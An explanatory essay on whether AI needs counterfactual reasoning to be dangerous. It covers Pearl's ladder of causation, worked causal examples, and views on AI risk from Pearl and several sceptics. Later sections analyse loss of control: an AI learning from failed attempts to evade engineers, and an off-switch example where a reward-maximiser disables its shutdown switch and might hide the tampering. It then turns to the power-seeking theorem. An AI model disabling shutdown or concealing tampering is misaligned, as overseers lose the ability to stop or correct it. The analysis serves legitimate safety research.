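# Whether AI must be able to answer counterfactual questions before it can pose a serious threat

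## What is a counterfactual question?

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened if something had been different, given what did happen. For example, would a patient who took a drug and recovered have recovered without it? Since the 1990s, researchers in causal inference, who study how to work out causes and effects from data, have given such questions an exact mathematical meaning. A computer can now calculate the answers if someone supplies a detailed enough model of the case.

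Some people hold that an artificial intelligence (AI) system that cannot answer counterfactual questions lacks the understanding it would need to be seriously dangerous. Whether they are right depends heavily on what "counterfactual" means. In the mathematics of causation, a counterfactual question is about how a past event would have turned out if something had been different. In ordinary speech, the term also covers forecasts of what an action will do, and a system might be able to make these forecasts without being able to answer the questions about the past.

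### The ladder of causation

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorts questions about causes and effects into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. *The Book of Why* (Pearl and Mackenzie, 2018) explains the levels using the example of a shop that sells toothpaste and dental floss.

Associational questions are at the bottom, and are about what tends to go with what. An example is how likely a customer who buys toothpaste is to buy floss as well. The shop can answer this from its sales records by working out what share of toothpaste buyers also bought floss. The notation is P(Y | X), the probability of Y given that one sees X.

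Interventional questions come next. They concern the results of actions. What will happen to floss sales if the shop doubles the price of toothpaste? The notation is P(Y | do(X)), where "do" means that somebody sets X instead of just observing it. Old sales records may mislead even if toothpaste once cost twice as much. Perhaps there was a shortage then, and every other shop had raised its price too, so customers had nowhere cheaper to go. Raising the price in one shop alone could affect sales quite differently. The manager could run an experiment, but a sufficiently accurate causal model of her customers sometimes makes that unnecessary.

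Counterfactual questions are at the top of the causal hierarchy. One example is whether a customer who bought toothpaste yesterday at the usual price would still have bought it if the price had been double. In symbols, this is P(Y<sub>x</sub> = y | X = x′, Y = y′), the probability that Y would have been y if X had been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. The shop can try a new price tomorrow, but it cannot rerun yesterday with the same customer in the same mood.

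A second example from the same book shows how the reasoning changes from level to level. A court orders an execution, a captain signals two soldiers, and both fire. Either shot is enough to kill the prisoner, and neither soldier normally fires without a signal. An onlooker who sees the left soldier fire can conclude that the right one fired too, because the left soldier would have fired only on the captain's signal. Now suppose that the left soldier decides to fire without waiting for a signal. The prisoner dies, but the onlooker has no grounds for thinking that the right soldier fired, because the left soldier's shot is no longer evidence of a signal.

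A counterfactual question is whether the prisoner, who is now dead, would have lived if the soldier on the left had not fired. He would not, because we can infer from his death that the captain gave the signal, so the soldier on the right also fired, and that bullet would have killed him. Answering the question requires reasoning backwards from the death to the signal, then forwards to what would have happened if the soldier on the left had not fired.

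### Structural causal models

The formal tool for this reasoning is the structural causal model, a set of equations saying how each variable is produced by its causes and by unobserved background factors. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four ingredients:

- background variables U, whose values come from outside the model;
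- observed variables V;
- a function for each observed variable, which computes its value from other observed variables and from background factors;
- a probability distribution P(U) over the background variables.

The equations work in only one direction. Y ← f(X, U) means that X and U produce Y, and it cannot be rearranged like an equation in ordinary algebra. Each equation also represents a separate mechanism. In the model, an action that sets X to some value replaces the equation for X with that value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

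A dice game shows how seeing differs from doing. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a game in which someone rolls two dice and tells the players only the sum, X, and the difference, Y. A player who sees that the sum is 2 knows that both dice show one, so the difference must be zero: P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. If the scorekeeper instead reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the report doesn't affect the dice, so the difference is zero with its usual probability: P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) = 1/6.

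The same chapter gives a more complex example, a fictional drug for which each level leads to a different conclusion. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Of these resistant patients, 95 percent have high blood pressure, and no other patients do. Doctors give the drug to 90 percent of patients with high blood pressure and to 10 percent of everyone else. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70 percent of resistant patients and 30 percent of the others survive.

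This drug does harm on average, since 25 percent of patients would survive if everybody took it and 40 percent would survive if nobody did. The hospital's records make it look beneficial, because 74 percent of treated patients survive, against 32 percent of untreated ones. A health official who relied on those records and gave the drug to everybody would do great damage. Whether the doctors were wrong to prescribe it is a question about particular patients, so answering it requires the top level. The doctors were giving the drug to the right people, since only about 2 percent of the untreated patients who died would have lived with it, and about 89 percent of the untreated patients who survived would have died had they taken it.

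### How to answer a counterfactual question

Given a structural causal model, Pearl's procedure for answering a counterfactual question has three steps.

1. *Abduction.* Use what happened to infer the background factors, replacing P(U) with the probability of U given the evidence.
2. *Action.* Change the variable in question, by deleting its equation and inserting the imagined value.
3. *Prediction.* Recompute the outcome from the changed equations and the inferred background factors.

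In the firing-squad story, abduction means inferring the court's order from the prisoner's death, action means changing the model so that one soldier does not fire, and prediction means working out that the prisoner still dies. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, stresses that these steps define what a counterfactual is within such a model, rather than estimate a quantity that already has a meaning apart from the model.

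The levels of the ladder correspond to parts of the procedure. As *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out, leaving out the action step gives an associational question, and leaving out abduction while keeping the action gives an interventional one. Each step is common on its own. A doctor infers hidden conditions from evidence when making a diagnosis, and anyone forecasting the result of an action works out the effect of a change. The difficult part is getting equations good enough to support both steps at once, because the answer can depend on exactly how the background factors enter them.

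The recipe holds the background conditions fixed and explains the imagined difference by breaking one of the causal laws. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) sets out a rival reading, which keeps the laws and lets the background vary. On that reading, if the soldier on the left had not fired, it would have been because no order came, so the prisoner would be alive. People sometimes talk this way, but Pearl's reading is standard in causal inference, and the arguments about AI that cite the ladder rely on it.

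### Two coins

A small example shows how much more is needed to answer a counterfactual question than an interventional one. Let X = 1 if a patient receives a treatment, and let Y = 1 if the patient recovers. A fair coin flip determines X, and a second, independent flip determines U, a hidden condition of the patient. Two rival models describe how patients recover. In model A, Y = U, so recovery depends only on the hidden condition and the treatment has no effect. In model B, Y = 1 exactly when X and U differ, so the treatment cures patients with U = 0 and prevents recovery in patients with U = 1.

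Two fair coins can fall in four ways, each with probability 1/4:

| X (treatment) | U (hidden condition) | Y in model A | Y in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An observer can see X and Y but never U. In model A, each of the four combinations of X and Y appears in exactly one row, so each has probability 1/4. The same is true of model B, where the last two rows are swapped. The observed distributions are therefore identical, and no one could distinguish the models using hospital records, however many they had.

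Next, a researcher runs a trial and assigns the treatment herself. In model A, Y equals U whatever she does, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) are both 0.5. In model B, a treated patient recovers if U = 0 and an untreated patient recovers if U = 1, each of which has probability 0.5. Under either model, half the patients in each arm recover.

Suppose one patient received the treatment and recovered (X = 1, Y = 1). Would she have recovered without it?

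In model A, Y = U, so abduction gives U = 1. Setting X to 0 doesn't change the equation for Y, so Y is still 1, and she would have recovered without the treatment with probability 1. In model B, Y is 1 only when X and U differ. She recovered with X = 1, so U = 0. Setting X to 0 makes X and U equal, so Y becomes 0, and the probability that she would have recovered without the treatment is 0.

So two models that agree on every observation and on the result of every possible trial of the treatment imply opposite answers about the same woman. Bareinboim and colleagues use a very similar example, adapted from Pearl's earlier book *Causality*, and prove that such gaps between the levels are normal.

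A doctor deciding whether to treat the next patient, and knowing nothing about the patient's hidden condition, doesn't need to know which model is true, because the patient's chances are even either way. A court does need to know if it has to decide whether the treatment saved or harmed somebody. The difference also matters to a medical researcher. If model B is true, U is well worth finding, because a doctor who could measure it would be able to cure everybody.

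### Looking back and looking forward

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, summarizes the two upper levels as "What if I act?" and "What if I had acted differently?" Grammar does not reliably distinguish them. "What would happen if we banned cigarettes?" contains "would" but is a forecast. A counterfactual question takes the known outcome of one course of action as evidence and asks what the outcome of a different course would have been in the same case. A forecast can draw on any number of facts about a patient, such as her age and blood pressure, but not on how her treatment turned out, because that has not happened yet. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes the contrast as one of scope, with interventions capturing average effects across a population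 or part of one and counterfactuals concerning specific individuals.

Outside technical work, the distinction between interventional and counterfactual questions tends to disappear. The introduction to Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), an interview with Pearl, describes counterfactual questions as questions about how causal relationships would change under some intervention, which belong to the middle level of the ladder. Pearl separates the two in the interview itself, giving "What if we ban cigarettes?" as an example of reasoning about interventions and "What if I had finished high school?" as an example of what he calls introspection.

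Statisticians also mix counterfactual questions with interventional ones. *Causal Models*, an online teaching text, uses "counterfactuals" as another name for potential outcomes, which are the results that the same person would have with and without a treatment. Yet the average difference between those results across a population is an interventional quantity, and an ordinary randomised trial can measure it.

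Pearl's own writing can also cause confusion. He observes that one can rephrase the forecast about doubling a price as a counterfactual by asking what would happen had the price been twice its current value. He is right that a model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer interventional ones, though the reverse does not hold. He calls the top level "imagining," but he and Mackenzie also describe early humans planning a mammoth hunt by imagining and comparing the results of several strategies. By the book's definitions, predicting the effects of possible actions and choosing among them belongs to the middle level.

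Law and psychology usually use "counterfactual" in the looking-back sense. Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024), an interview with the psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg, cites the legal "but for" test: but for the defendant's speeding through a red light, the plaintiff would not have been hurt. Gerstenberg also gives the example of a small child who puts things into the basket on a shopping trip. Anyone watching can see that the child means to help, but judging whether the child did help requires comparing the trip with the same trip without the child, which might well have gone faster.

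Much of the dispute about dangerous AI depends on which sense of "counterfactual question" a speaker has in mind. In the broad sense, the term includes forecasts of what an action would bring about. A machine that cannot answer any of these questions could hardly steer events on purpose towards any goal, harmful or otherwise, so the case for calling it harmless has some force. In the narrow sense, the term covers only questions about the past, such as whether another move would have prevented a setback. A machine that fails only at these may well learn more slowly, but it can still predict what would follow from each thing it might do next, so the gap does not by itself prevent it from choosing its next move well. The argument that the first machine is harmless therefore does not apply to the second, though someone who uses one word for both failures may apply it to both without noticing.

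Pearl and his colleagues allow for purposeful action below the top of the ladder. Pearl and Mackenzie place early tool users on the interventional level if they planned their actions. They say the top level adds a theory of why the tool works and what to do when it fails. Pearl writes that AI planners gain interventional knowledge by exercising the actions open to them. Bareinboim and colleagues' table of the levels puts reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward through trial and error, at the interventional level. But that classification covers a whole family of methods, so it doesn't establish what any one trained system can do.

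### Two limited systems and three kinds of harm

A *system limited to associations* has no model of the effects of actions, so it fails at both interventional and counterfactual questions. Pearl and Mackenzie put the learning machines of their day in this class. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, still puts virtually all current large language models there, arguing that they learn only from observational data. Tests of actual systems can help show whether this argument from training data is correct.

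A *system limited to predicting actions* answers interventional questions well but cannot answer counterfactual ones. In the two-coin example, it would correctly predict even odds of recovery with or without the treatment, but it could not determine whether the treatment helped the woman who recovered. Both systems are idealized. A real one might answer counterfactual questions about billiard balls but fail at those about epidemics.

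*Catastrophic harm* is harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of vital institutions or the permanent loss of human control. *Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. *Misuse* is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system. Most misuse, such as fraud, is far less severe than a catastrophe. In misuse, a person supplies the goal and may supply much of the causal knowledge, so a gap in the system's understanding need not limit the harm as it might when the system acts alone.

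## What is the argument that AI is not a serious threat without counterfactual reasoning?

The argument is that a machine which cannot work out what would have happened under different circumstances understands too little to be seriously dangerous, however fluent it sounds. No prominent researcher appears to have published it in full. Several have published parts of it, though, and a reconstruction from those parts has three premises and a conclusion:

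1. An AI system is a serious threat only if it has general intelligence, or is at least an agent that can outmanoeuvre people.
2. A system can have general intelligence, or outmanoeuvre people, only if it can answer counterfactual questions.
3. AI systems of the present kind cannot answer counterfactual questions.
4. Therefore, AI systems of the present kind are not a serious threat.

General intelligence is, roughly, the ability to do almost any intellectual task that people can do. Researchers also call it strong AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI).

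The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Premises 1 and 2 together amount to the general claim that AI must be able to reason counterfactually before it can be a serious threat. Premise 3 only applies that claim to the systems of a particular time. Someone could accept the first two premises and still be alarmed if a laboratory had just built a machine with this ability. The argument also doesn't imply that every machine with the ability is dangerous, since a program that only answered counterfactual questions about firing squads would not threaten anyone.

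The conclusion also applies only to current systems. To show that these systems will stay harmless as companies make them larger, a defender must also claim that more data and computing power won't enable them to answer counterfactual questions.

### Facts and definitions

Premise 3 is the most plainly empirical of the three, since researchers can ask a system counterfactual questions and mark its answers. Pearl has sometimes defended it on mathematical grounds. In 2018 he told Quanta Magazine that associations are not enough for reasoning about actions or alternative pasts, and called this "a mathematical fact, not opinion." The mathematics shows that data from one level of the ladder are generally not enough to answer questions at the next level, but it cannot show what a particular system has learned from other sources. Pearl has since accepted that text written by people can contain causal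 information.

Premise 2 may be a definition or a factual claim, depending on what general intelligence means. In *Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and the Big Questions*, the last chapter of *The Book of Why*, Pearl says that a strong AI should be able to reflect on its actions, learn from past mistakes, and understand the statement "I should have acted differently," which he interprets as a counterfactual. This definition makes counterfactual reasoning part of general intelligence. But premise 1 then becomes much harder to believe, because it now means that only a machine capable of self-criticism, or one that can outmanoeuvre people by some other means, could be a serious threat.

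General intelligence could instead be defined by performance, such as doing nearly all the work that people do. Premise 1 is more plausible under this definition, because a machine that capable would have many ways to do harm. But premise 2 becomes a factual claim that needs evidence, because a machine might do the same work without counterfactual reasoning. The argument is valid only if both premises use the same definition.

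The phrase "outmanoeuvre people" needs narrowing too. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, yet Pearl places deep-learning systems like it on the lowest level of the ladder. He explains its success by saying that the board position and the rules of Go already amount to an adequate causal model of the game. He expects the limitation to matter in fields such as medicine, economics and social affairs, where a system observes events but has to guess at their underlying causes. Premise 2 is therefore best read as a claim about contests in the open world, where the machine isn't given the rules.

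### "Serious threat" and "precondition"

A serious threat could mean any catastrophic harm, including harm through misuse or accident, or it could mean loss of control alone. A precondition could be something logically necessary, so that no conceivable machine could do without it, or something that machines need in practice. These choices produce four different claims:

| | Any catastrophic harm | Loss of control only |
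|---|---|---|
| **Logically necessary** | No conceivable system without the ability could cause a catastrophe. | No conceivable system without the ability could escape human control. |
| **Needed in practice** | No system without the ability that people are likely to build could cause a catastrophe. | No system without the ability that people are likely to build could escape human control. |

Both claims in the first row are claims of logical necessity, so a single coherent example can refute either one, even if it describes a machine that nobody could build. Against the broader claim, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, cite the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which sets off nuclear bombs whenever certain recorded conditions hold and understands nothing. Against the claim about loss of control, one can imagine an enormous table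 that lists a winning response to every possible situation, although nobody could build it.

The claim about catastrophes in practice is a prediction about how disasters will happen, and Richards and his colleagues give reasons to doubt it. They are sceptical about rogue AI, but they call mass death from the misuse of non-superintelligent AI "a real possibility". They also think an accident involving, say, automated nuclear weapons is more likely with a flawed and rather unintelligent system than with a brilliant one. Their essay also cites the Late Devonian period, when plants spread and diversified so fast that they changed the atmosphere, which scientists believe helped to cause the loss of three-quarters of all species. Many of those species were probably more intelligent than plants. The comparison with AI is loose, since plants had millions of years and no one was trying to stop them,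 but it shows that something can do enormous damage without outwitting its victims.

The remaining claim, about loss of control in practice, is the hardest to dismiss by reasoning alone, because it depends on what real systems can do against real opponents.

### Pearl on the dangers of AI, 2018 to 2026

Pearl has done more than anyone to gain respect for premises 2 and 3, but he has never used them to argue that AI is safe. In their May 2018 Wall Street Journal essay, *AI Can't Reason Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie wrote that questions such as "What if I had acted differently?" lay behind the cognitive advances that made us human and were still missing from machines. They said machines would need counterfactual reasoning, the top level of the ladder, to deal with responsibility, blame and self-improvement. They did not discuss whether machines were safer without it.

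Later that year, the technology writer Martin Ford published *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews. Ford asked whether the capability to think causally was critical to achieving general AI, and Pearl replied, "I have no doubt that it is essential," though he was not sure that it was sufficient. Thinking causally includes predicting the effects of actions as well as reasoning about counterfactuals, although people sometimes cite this kind of remark as if it were about counterfactuals alone. A machine that could only predict the effects of actions would have part of the capability Ford was asking about. Elsewhere in the interview, Pearl gives a separate reason for wanting the top level, counterfactual reasoning. He says that imagining worlds that do not exist helps people come up with new theories and inventions.

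He told Ford that he saw no theoretical obstacle to general AI. He also said that people were breeding a new species of intelligent animals, which would at first be domesticated, like chickens and dogs, but would eventually act for themselves. He said people should be very cautious about that, but admitted that he did not know how to be cautious without suppressing science.

The last chapter of *The Book of Why*, from the same year, is more optimistic. Pearl asks whether strong AI is a Pandora's box, and answers that people should be able to build machines that distinguish good from evil at least as reliably as humans do. He thinks many apocalyptic visions will lose their relevance once such machines exist. He sounded less confident in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Judea Pearl*, recorded after the book came out. There he said he was concerned about a new species that could exceed human abilities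 and take over the world, and that people did not even understand what controlling it would mean. He added that he knew too little to contribute much to the debate.

In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview for the American Statistical Association's magazine, Mackenzie (2023) asked his co-author, Pearl, what rules AI needed. Pearl said ChatGPT was "already dangerous", even though it was not general AI, because dictators or greedy businesses could use it to distort information and control part of a population. His answer directly contradicts the claim that harm requires general intelligence, although controlling part of a population is not necessarily catastrophic harm.

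The second danger was general AI itself. Pearl said that he used to feel safe about it, because people already take a similar risk with teenagers, who think faster than their parents, and education usually works. He no longer found this comparison reassuring, because AI might be a hundred million times faster. He said that however well people programmed a sense of responsibility into this new species, it might still decide to dominate the world.

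Mackenzie then suggested that it might be a good thing if ChatGPT was slowing progress towards general AI. Pearl said he was torn. He said ChatGPT was stupid and people were captivated by it, which might be a good thing because "maybe we are safe" from the new species he feared. This is the closest he came to the argument's conclusion, but he said "maybe" and meant only safety from the new species. He had just called ChatGPT dangerous in other ways. The safety he had in mind also came partly from distraction, since he thought money and effort were going into language models when they could have gone into what he considers the correct way of building AI. If so, the protection lasts only until researchers change direction.

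He took much the same position in January 2026 in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), an episode of the writer Sam Harris's podcast Making Sense. He called language models impressive and a step forward, but said they had not brought general AI much closer. In his view, they summarize models of the world that people have already written down. For example, a language model trained on medical texts gets doctors' interpretations of what treatments do, whereas a scientist would have to work from the raw hospital data. He argued that enlarging these systems would not overcome the mathematical limits described by the ladder, and that general AI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

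However, when Harris asked whether a general AI might improve itself and escape human control, Pearl said he saw no computational barrier to it. He dismissed risk estimates such as 20 percent or 5 percent, saying nobody has a way to calculate them. He also doubted that any design could guarantee such a system would stay aligned with human survival. He argued that an intelligent system has to explore its surroundings, much as a baby in a crib finds out which toys make a noise, and that those surroundings include people.

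This last point links the missing ability to the danger more closely than anything he said in 2018. Pearl had told Ford that children and scientists both learn causal structure through "playful manipulation". If machines have to learn it the same way, a machine that understands causes will probably also experiment on its environment. So Pearl can consistently believe that today's systems lack something essential and that their successors may be extremely dangerous. He takes the missing ability as a reason to think that general AI is some way off, but he does not infer that AI is harmless in the meantime.

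### Other sceptics

TechTalks' *Does artificial intelligence threaten human extinction?* (2023) states the conclusion most clearly, saying that large language models are "just not capable of presenting a direct existential threat to humanity". It argues that these models follow statistical patterns, so they succeed at a task when the patterns in their training text are consistent with it and fail otherwise. They can pass a bar exam without knowing any law, and ChatGPT wrote a brief for two American lawyers that cited six cases it had made up.

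This complaint is that AI lacks understanding in general, and counterfactual reasoning would be only one part of what is missing. It is also weaker than it looks because, if a model can do whatever the patterns in its training text support, the invented court cases don't show which dangerous tasks those patterns support. The lawyers still filed the brief, so the system's ignorance did not stop people from relying on it. The word "direct" also leaves open what people might do with the system.

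Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of the 475 researchers surveyed, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The report lists causal and counterfactual reasoning among the limitations of current AI, along with long-term planning, memory and the ability to keep learning. This supports premise 3 as of early 2025, and the added claim that size alone will not fix the problem. But counterfactual reasoning is only one item on the list, and a researcher among the 76 percent might have had another limitation in mind, such as memory.

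Richards and his colleagues also mention that AI models sometimes fail at causal inference, but they assume for the sake of argument that future systems will overcome such failures and become superintelligent. Their case against human extinction is that AI systems need people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations, and that automating all of this would take a long time and give people many chances to intervene. If this is right, loss of control is unlikely even with a machine that reasons perfectly about counterfactuals, so their argument does not depend on premise 2.

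Ilya Shpitser, a causal-inference researcher at Johns Hopkins University and an expert on counterfactuals, doubts that AI is what people should fear, but he does not say that machines are safe because they cannot reason about counterfactuals. In *All of IlyaShpitser's Comments + Replies*, which collects his posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, he mentions that he once gave a talk on using causal graphs to solve Newcomb-type problems, which are puzzles about how to make a choice that someone has already predicted. He now considers such work irrelevant to AI safety, and says that people who want to worry about the end of the world can worry about climate change, pandemics and the rise of fascism.

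Harris suggested to Pearl that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a well-known critic of language models, might think a machine could not form goals its makers had not anticipated. Harris was guessing at LeCun's view, which would in any case be a claim about a machine's goals, not about whether it needs counterfactual reasoning to be a threat. A machine could have excellent causal understanding and no goals of its own, or harmful goals and poor causal understanding.

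### The argument at its strongest

The best version of the argument is about loss of control, and what an AI system would need in practice to take lasting control away from people. The system would be in a situation nobody had ever faced, so precedent would be of limited use, and its opponents would change their behaviour once they noticed the attempt. Some of its plans would fail, and it would have to work out whether a plan had failed because of, for example, a badly worded message or because an engineer happened to check the logs that day. To do that, it would have to ask whether the plan would have succeeded with a different message, given everything else that happened, which is a counterfactual question in the narrow sense. A system that could not answer such questions might keep correcting the wrong mistake while its opponents learned from each encounter.

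Human history offers some support for this argument. Pearl and Mackenzie note that in roughly the last 50,000 years people became able to change their environment and their own abilities dramatically faster than before. They connect this change with the power to imagine things that do not exist. If imagination gave humans power over other species, a machine without it seems unlikely to take over. But humans are a single case, and they also had language, large groups and hands, so this history shows only an association between imagination and power.

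Pearl gave Ford a simpler illustration. People once believed that bad air caused malaria, and anyone who still believed it would take a breathing mask into a swamp when they needed a mosquito net. A machine with a wrong theory would make similar errors. Yet Pearl says that people get from one theory to the next by trial and error, which means acting and watching the results. The example is good evidence that an effective agent needs causal understanding, but not that it has to reason about alternative pasts.

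Pearl's most technical reason for wanting the top level concerns choices that a machine has not yet made. Suppose a machine is about to do x and stops to ask what would happen if it did x′ instead. It can treat its own intention as evidence and calculate

P(Y<sub>x′</sub> = y′ | X = x),

the probability of outcome y′ under the alternative action, given that it was inclined towards x. Pearl's example is a former smoker who feels tempted to light a cigarette and should think about why. The temptation may reveal something about his condition that he could not otherwise observe.

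A change to the two-coin example shows how much this can help. In model B, patients recover exactly when the treatment X and their hidden condition U differ. Suppose a doctor's instinct always matches U, for reasons she is unaware of, so she feels inclined to treat the patients with U = 1 and not the others. If she follows her instinct, X equals U every time and nobody recovers. If she ignores it and flips a coin, half her patients recover, which is the most she could expect based on P(Y = 1 | do(X)) alone. If she does the opposite of her instinct, X and U always differ and everybody recovers.

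An agent that used its own inclinations as evidence could clearly beat one that did not. But the doctor could learn to do this without any theory of counterfactuals, by writing down her inclination before each decision, sometimes acting against it, and comparing the results. If she already had a good enough model, counterfactual reasoning would save her the time and effort of these experiments. That advantage is not enough to support Premise 2, which says that a system without counterfactual reasoning could not succeed at all.

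The argument is appealing partly because it names an ability researchers can test for. The firing-squad question has a right answer, while it is hard to say what evidence would show whether a machine "really understands" anything. If premises 1 and 2 were true, governments and laboratories would also know what to watch for before a system became dangerous. Pearl told Quanta about a possible sign, though he meant it as evidence of something like free will: robots playing soccer might start to say things like "You should have passed me the ball," and then play better. The improvement in play would be better evidence than the remark, which a robot could repeat without working anything out.

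A warning of this kind is useful only if people agree beforehand on what counts as passing the test. In 2023, after some prompting, ChatGPT gave Pearl a correct answer to the firing-squad question, but he still told Mackenzie that it had no causal model.

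## Does planning require counterfactual reasoning?

Planning does not require counterfactual reasoning in the narrow sense, because a planner only has to predict the outcome of each available action. Counterfactual reasoning can still improve a planner's choices, especially when a hidden factor influences both the action it is inclined to take and the outcome.

### How a planner chooses

Suppose a self-driving car comes round a bend and a lorry is stopped ahead. The car can brake hard, swerve or carry on. A simple planner chooses in three steps.

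1. *Predict.* For each action, use a world model to estimate the probability of each outcome.
2. *Score.* Multiply the probability of each outcome by a number saying how good or bad it is, and add up the results.
3. *Choose.* Take the action with the highest score.

Say that a scrape counts as −10, a serious crash as −100 and no collision as 0. With some invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

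| Action | Chance of a scrape | Chance of a serious crash | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 0.10 | 0.02 | −3 |
| Swerve | 0.30 | 0.05 | −8 |
| Carry on | 0 | 0.90 | −90 |

The car brakes. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, writes the general rule as

EU(x) = Σ<sub>y</sub> P<sub>x</sub>(y) U(y),

where U(y) is the value of outcome y, and P<sub>x</sub>(y) is the probability of y if the agent does x. On the ladder of causation this is P(y | do(x)), so every probability in the table answers an interventional question.

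Planning with the associational probability P(y | x) would lead to bad decisions. Drivers brake hard mostly when they are about to hit something, so accident records probably show that hard braking and collisions go together. A planner that relied on those records might avoid braking. Pearl's own examples are patients who avoid the doctor to reduce their chance of being seriously ill, and people who tamper with barometers to prevent storms. A system limited to associations can therefore plan well only where the outcomes associated with an action happen to match the outcomes of taking it.

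*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a similar example, in which the counterfactual question is whether hard braking prevented an accident. The car does not need to answer this question before it acts.

The car takes only one of the three actions, so its predictions about the other two concern things that never happen. Many philosophers call such predictions counterfactual, and in this broad sense all planning is counterfactual. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* describes early theories of choice as assuming that there is always a fact about what would happen if you chose a given option. *Decision theory*, an essay on the website GreaterWrong, uses Pearl's causal networks to calculate what it calls counterfactual "would"s for actions that people will not take. But when the car scores swerving, it has not braked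 yet, so it has no outcome to reason back from. It makes the same kind of calculation for the action it will take as for the ones it will reject.

### Planning and causal understanding

A system can plan with very little causal understanding. A satellite navigation device compares predicted travel times for different routes using a map and traffic data that people supply, but it has no model of why traffic jams form. If a landslide blocks a road and nobody updates the map or traffic data, the device will keep sending drivers down that road. Causal understanding can also exist without planning. A program that correctly predicts how a reservoir will respond to any setting of its gates understands the reservoir in the relevant sense, but it can't plan until somebody adds a goal and a procedure for comparing settings.

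Some systems choose well without a world model. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and receives a reward. A simple learner stores the average reward of each action it has tried, usually repeats the one with the highest average, and occasionally tries another.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, place bandit problems at the interventional level, and one of their examples shows why. At an imaginary clinic, doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Older patients recover less often whichever treatment they take. With one choice of numbers, the clinic's records show that nobody on treatment 0 recovers and 25 percent of those on treatment 1 do. But 40 percent of patients would recover if everyone took treatment 0, and only 20 percent if everyone took treatment 1. A bandit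 learner that assigns the treatments itself, without regard to age, breaks the link between age and treatment. It will therefore find averages close to 40 and 20 percent and settle on treatment 0, without needing to represent age or the disease.

If the clinic bought a third treatment, however, the learner's averages would be no help in judging it. A planner with a good model of the disease could estimate the new treatment's effect before anyone took it. This difference also matters for safety, because a learner that only stores averages must try a harmful action before it can come to prefer it, and people may notice the early attempts. A planner can choose the action the first time it looks worthwhile.

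### An off switch

A hypothetical system has a task worth 10 if it finishes and nothing if it does not. The probability that an operator will stop it halfway is 0.4. Before starting, the system can disable the operator's off switch, which takes time and effort worth 1 and guarantees that it will finish.

- Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.
- Disabling it is worth 10 − 1 = 9.

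A system that maximises reward will disable the switch. To decide this, it needs only two predictions, P(finish | do(leave the switch)) = 0.6 and P(finish | do(disable the switch)) = 1. It needs some causal understanding, because it has to know that the switch can stop its work and that one of its actions would prevent this. It does not need to know whether it would have finished yesterday's task if the operator had not intervened, or have any desire to survive.

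More generally, the system does better by disabling the switch when the probability of a stop, multiplied by the value of the task, is greater than the loss from disabling it. Here the gain is 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the loss is 1. If the operator stopped only one task in twenty, the gain would be 0.5 and the system would leave the switch alone. A designer could also impose a penalty of more than 3 for tampering, although a system that could hide its tampering might avoid the penalty.

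The result also depends on the system having a goal that ignores the operator's reasons. Suppose the operator stops the system only when finishing would cause damage, and the system's goal counts that damage as −20. Disabling the switch is now worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) − 1 = −3, while leaving it is still worth 6. The system can do this calculation with interventional predictions too, so it leaves the switch alone because its goal is better, and its level on the ladder has not changed.

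Simpler systems might never find the option of disabling the off switch. A learner that stored average rewards would get 10 or 0 for ordinary tasks, averaging about 6, and would discover the reward of 9 only if it happened to disable the switch. A system limited to associations might wrongly infer that disabling the switch hinders its work. If engineers disable off switches mainly on faulty machines they are repairing, the records will link a disabled switch with unfinished work.

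### The power-seeking theorem

The numbers in the off-switch example are invented, but in many environments most goals would give a similar result. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves this for a precise meaning of "most".

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent acting over time. The model has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many different reward functions. An agent that has shut down has little power because it can't reach any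 other state.

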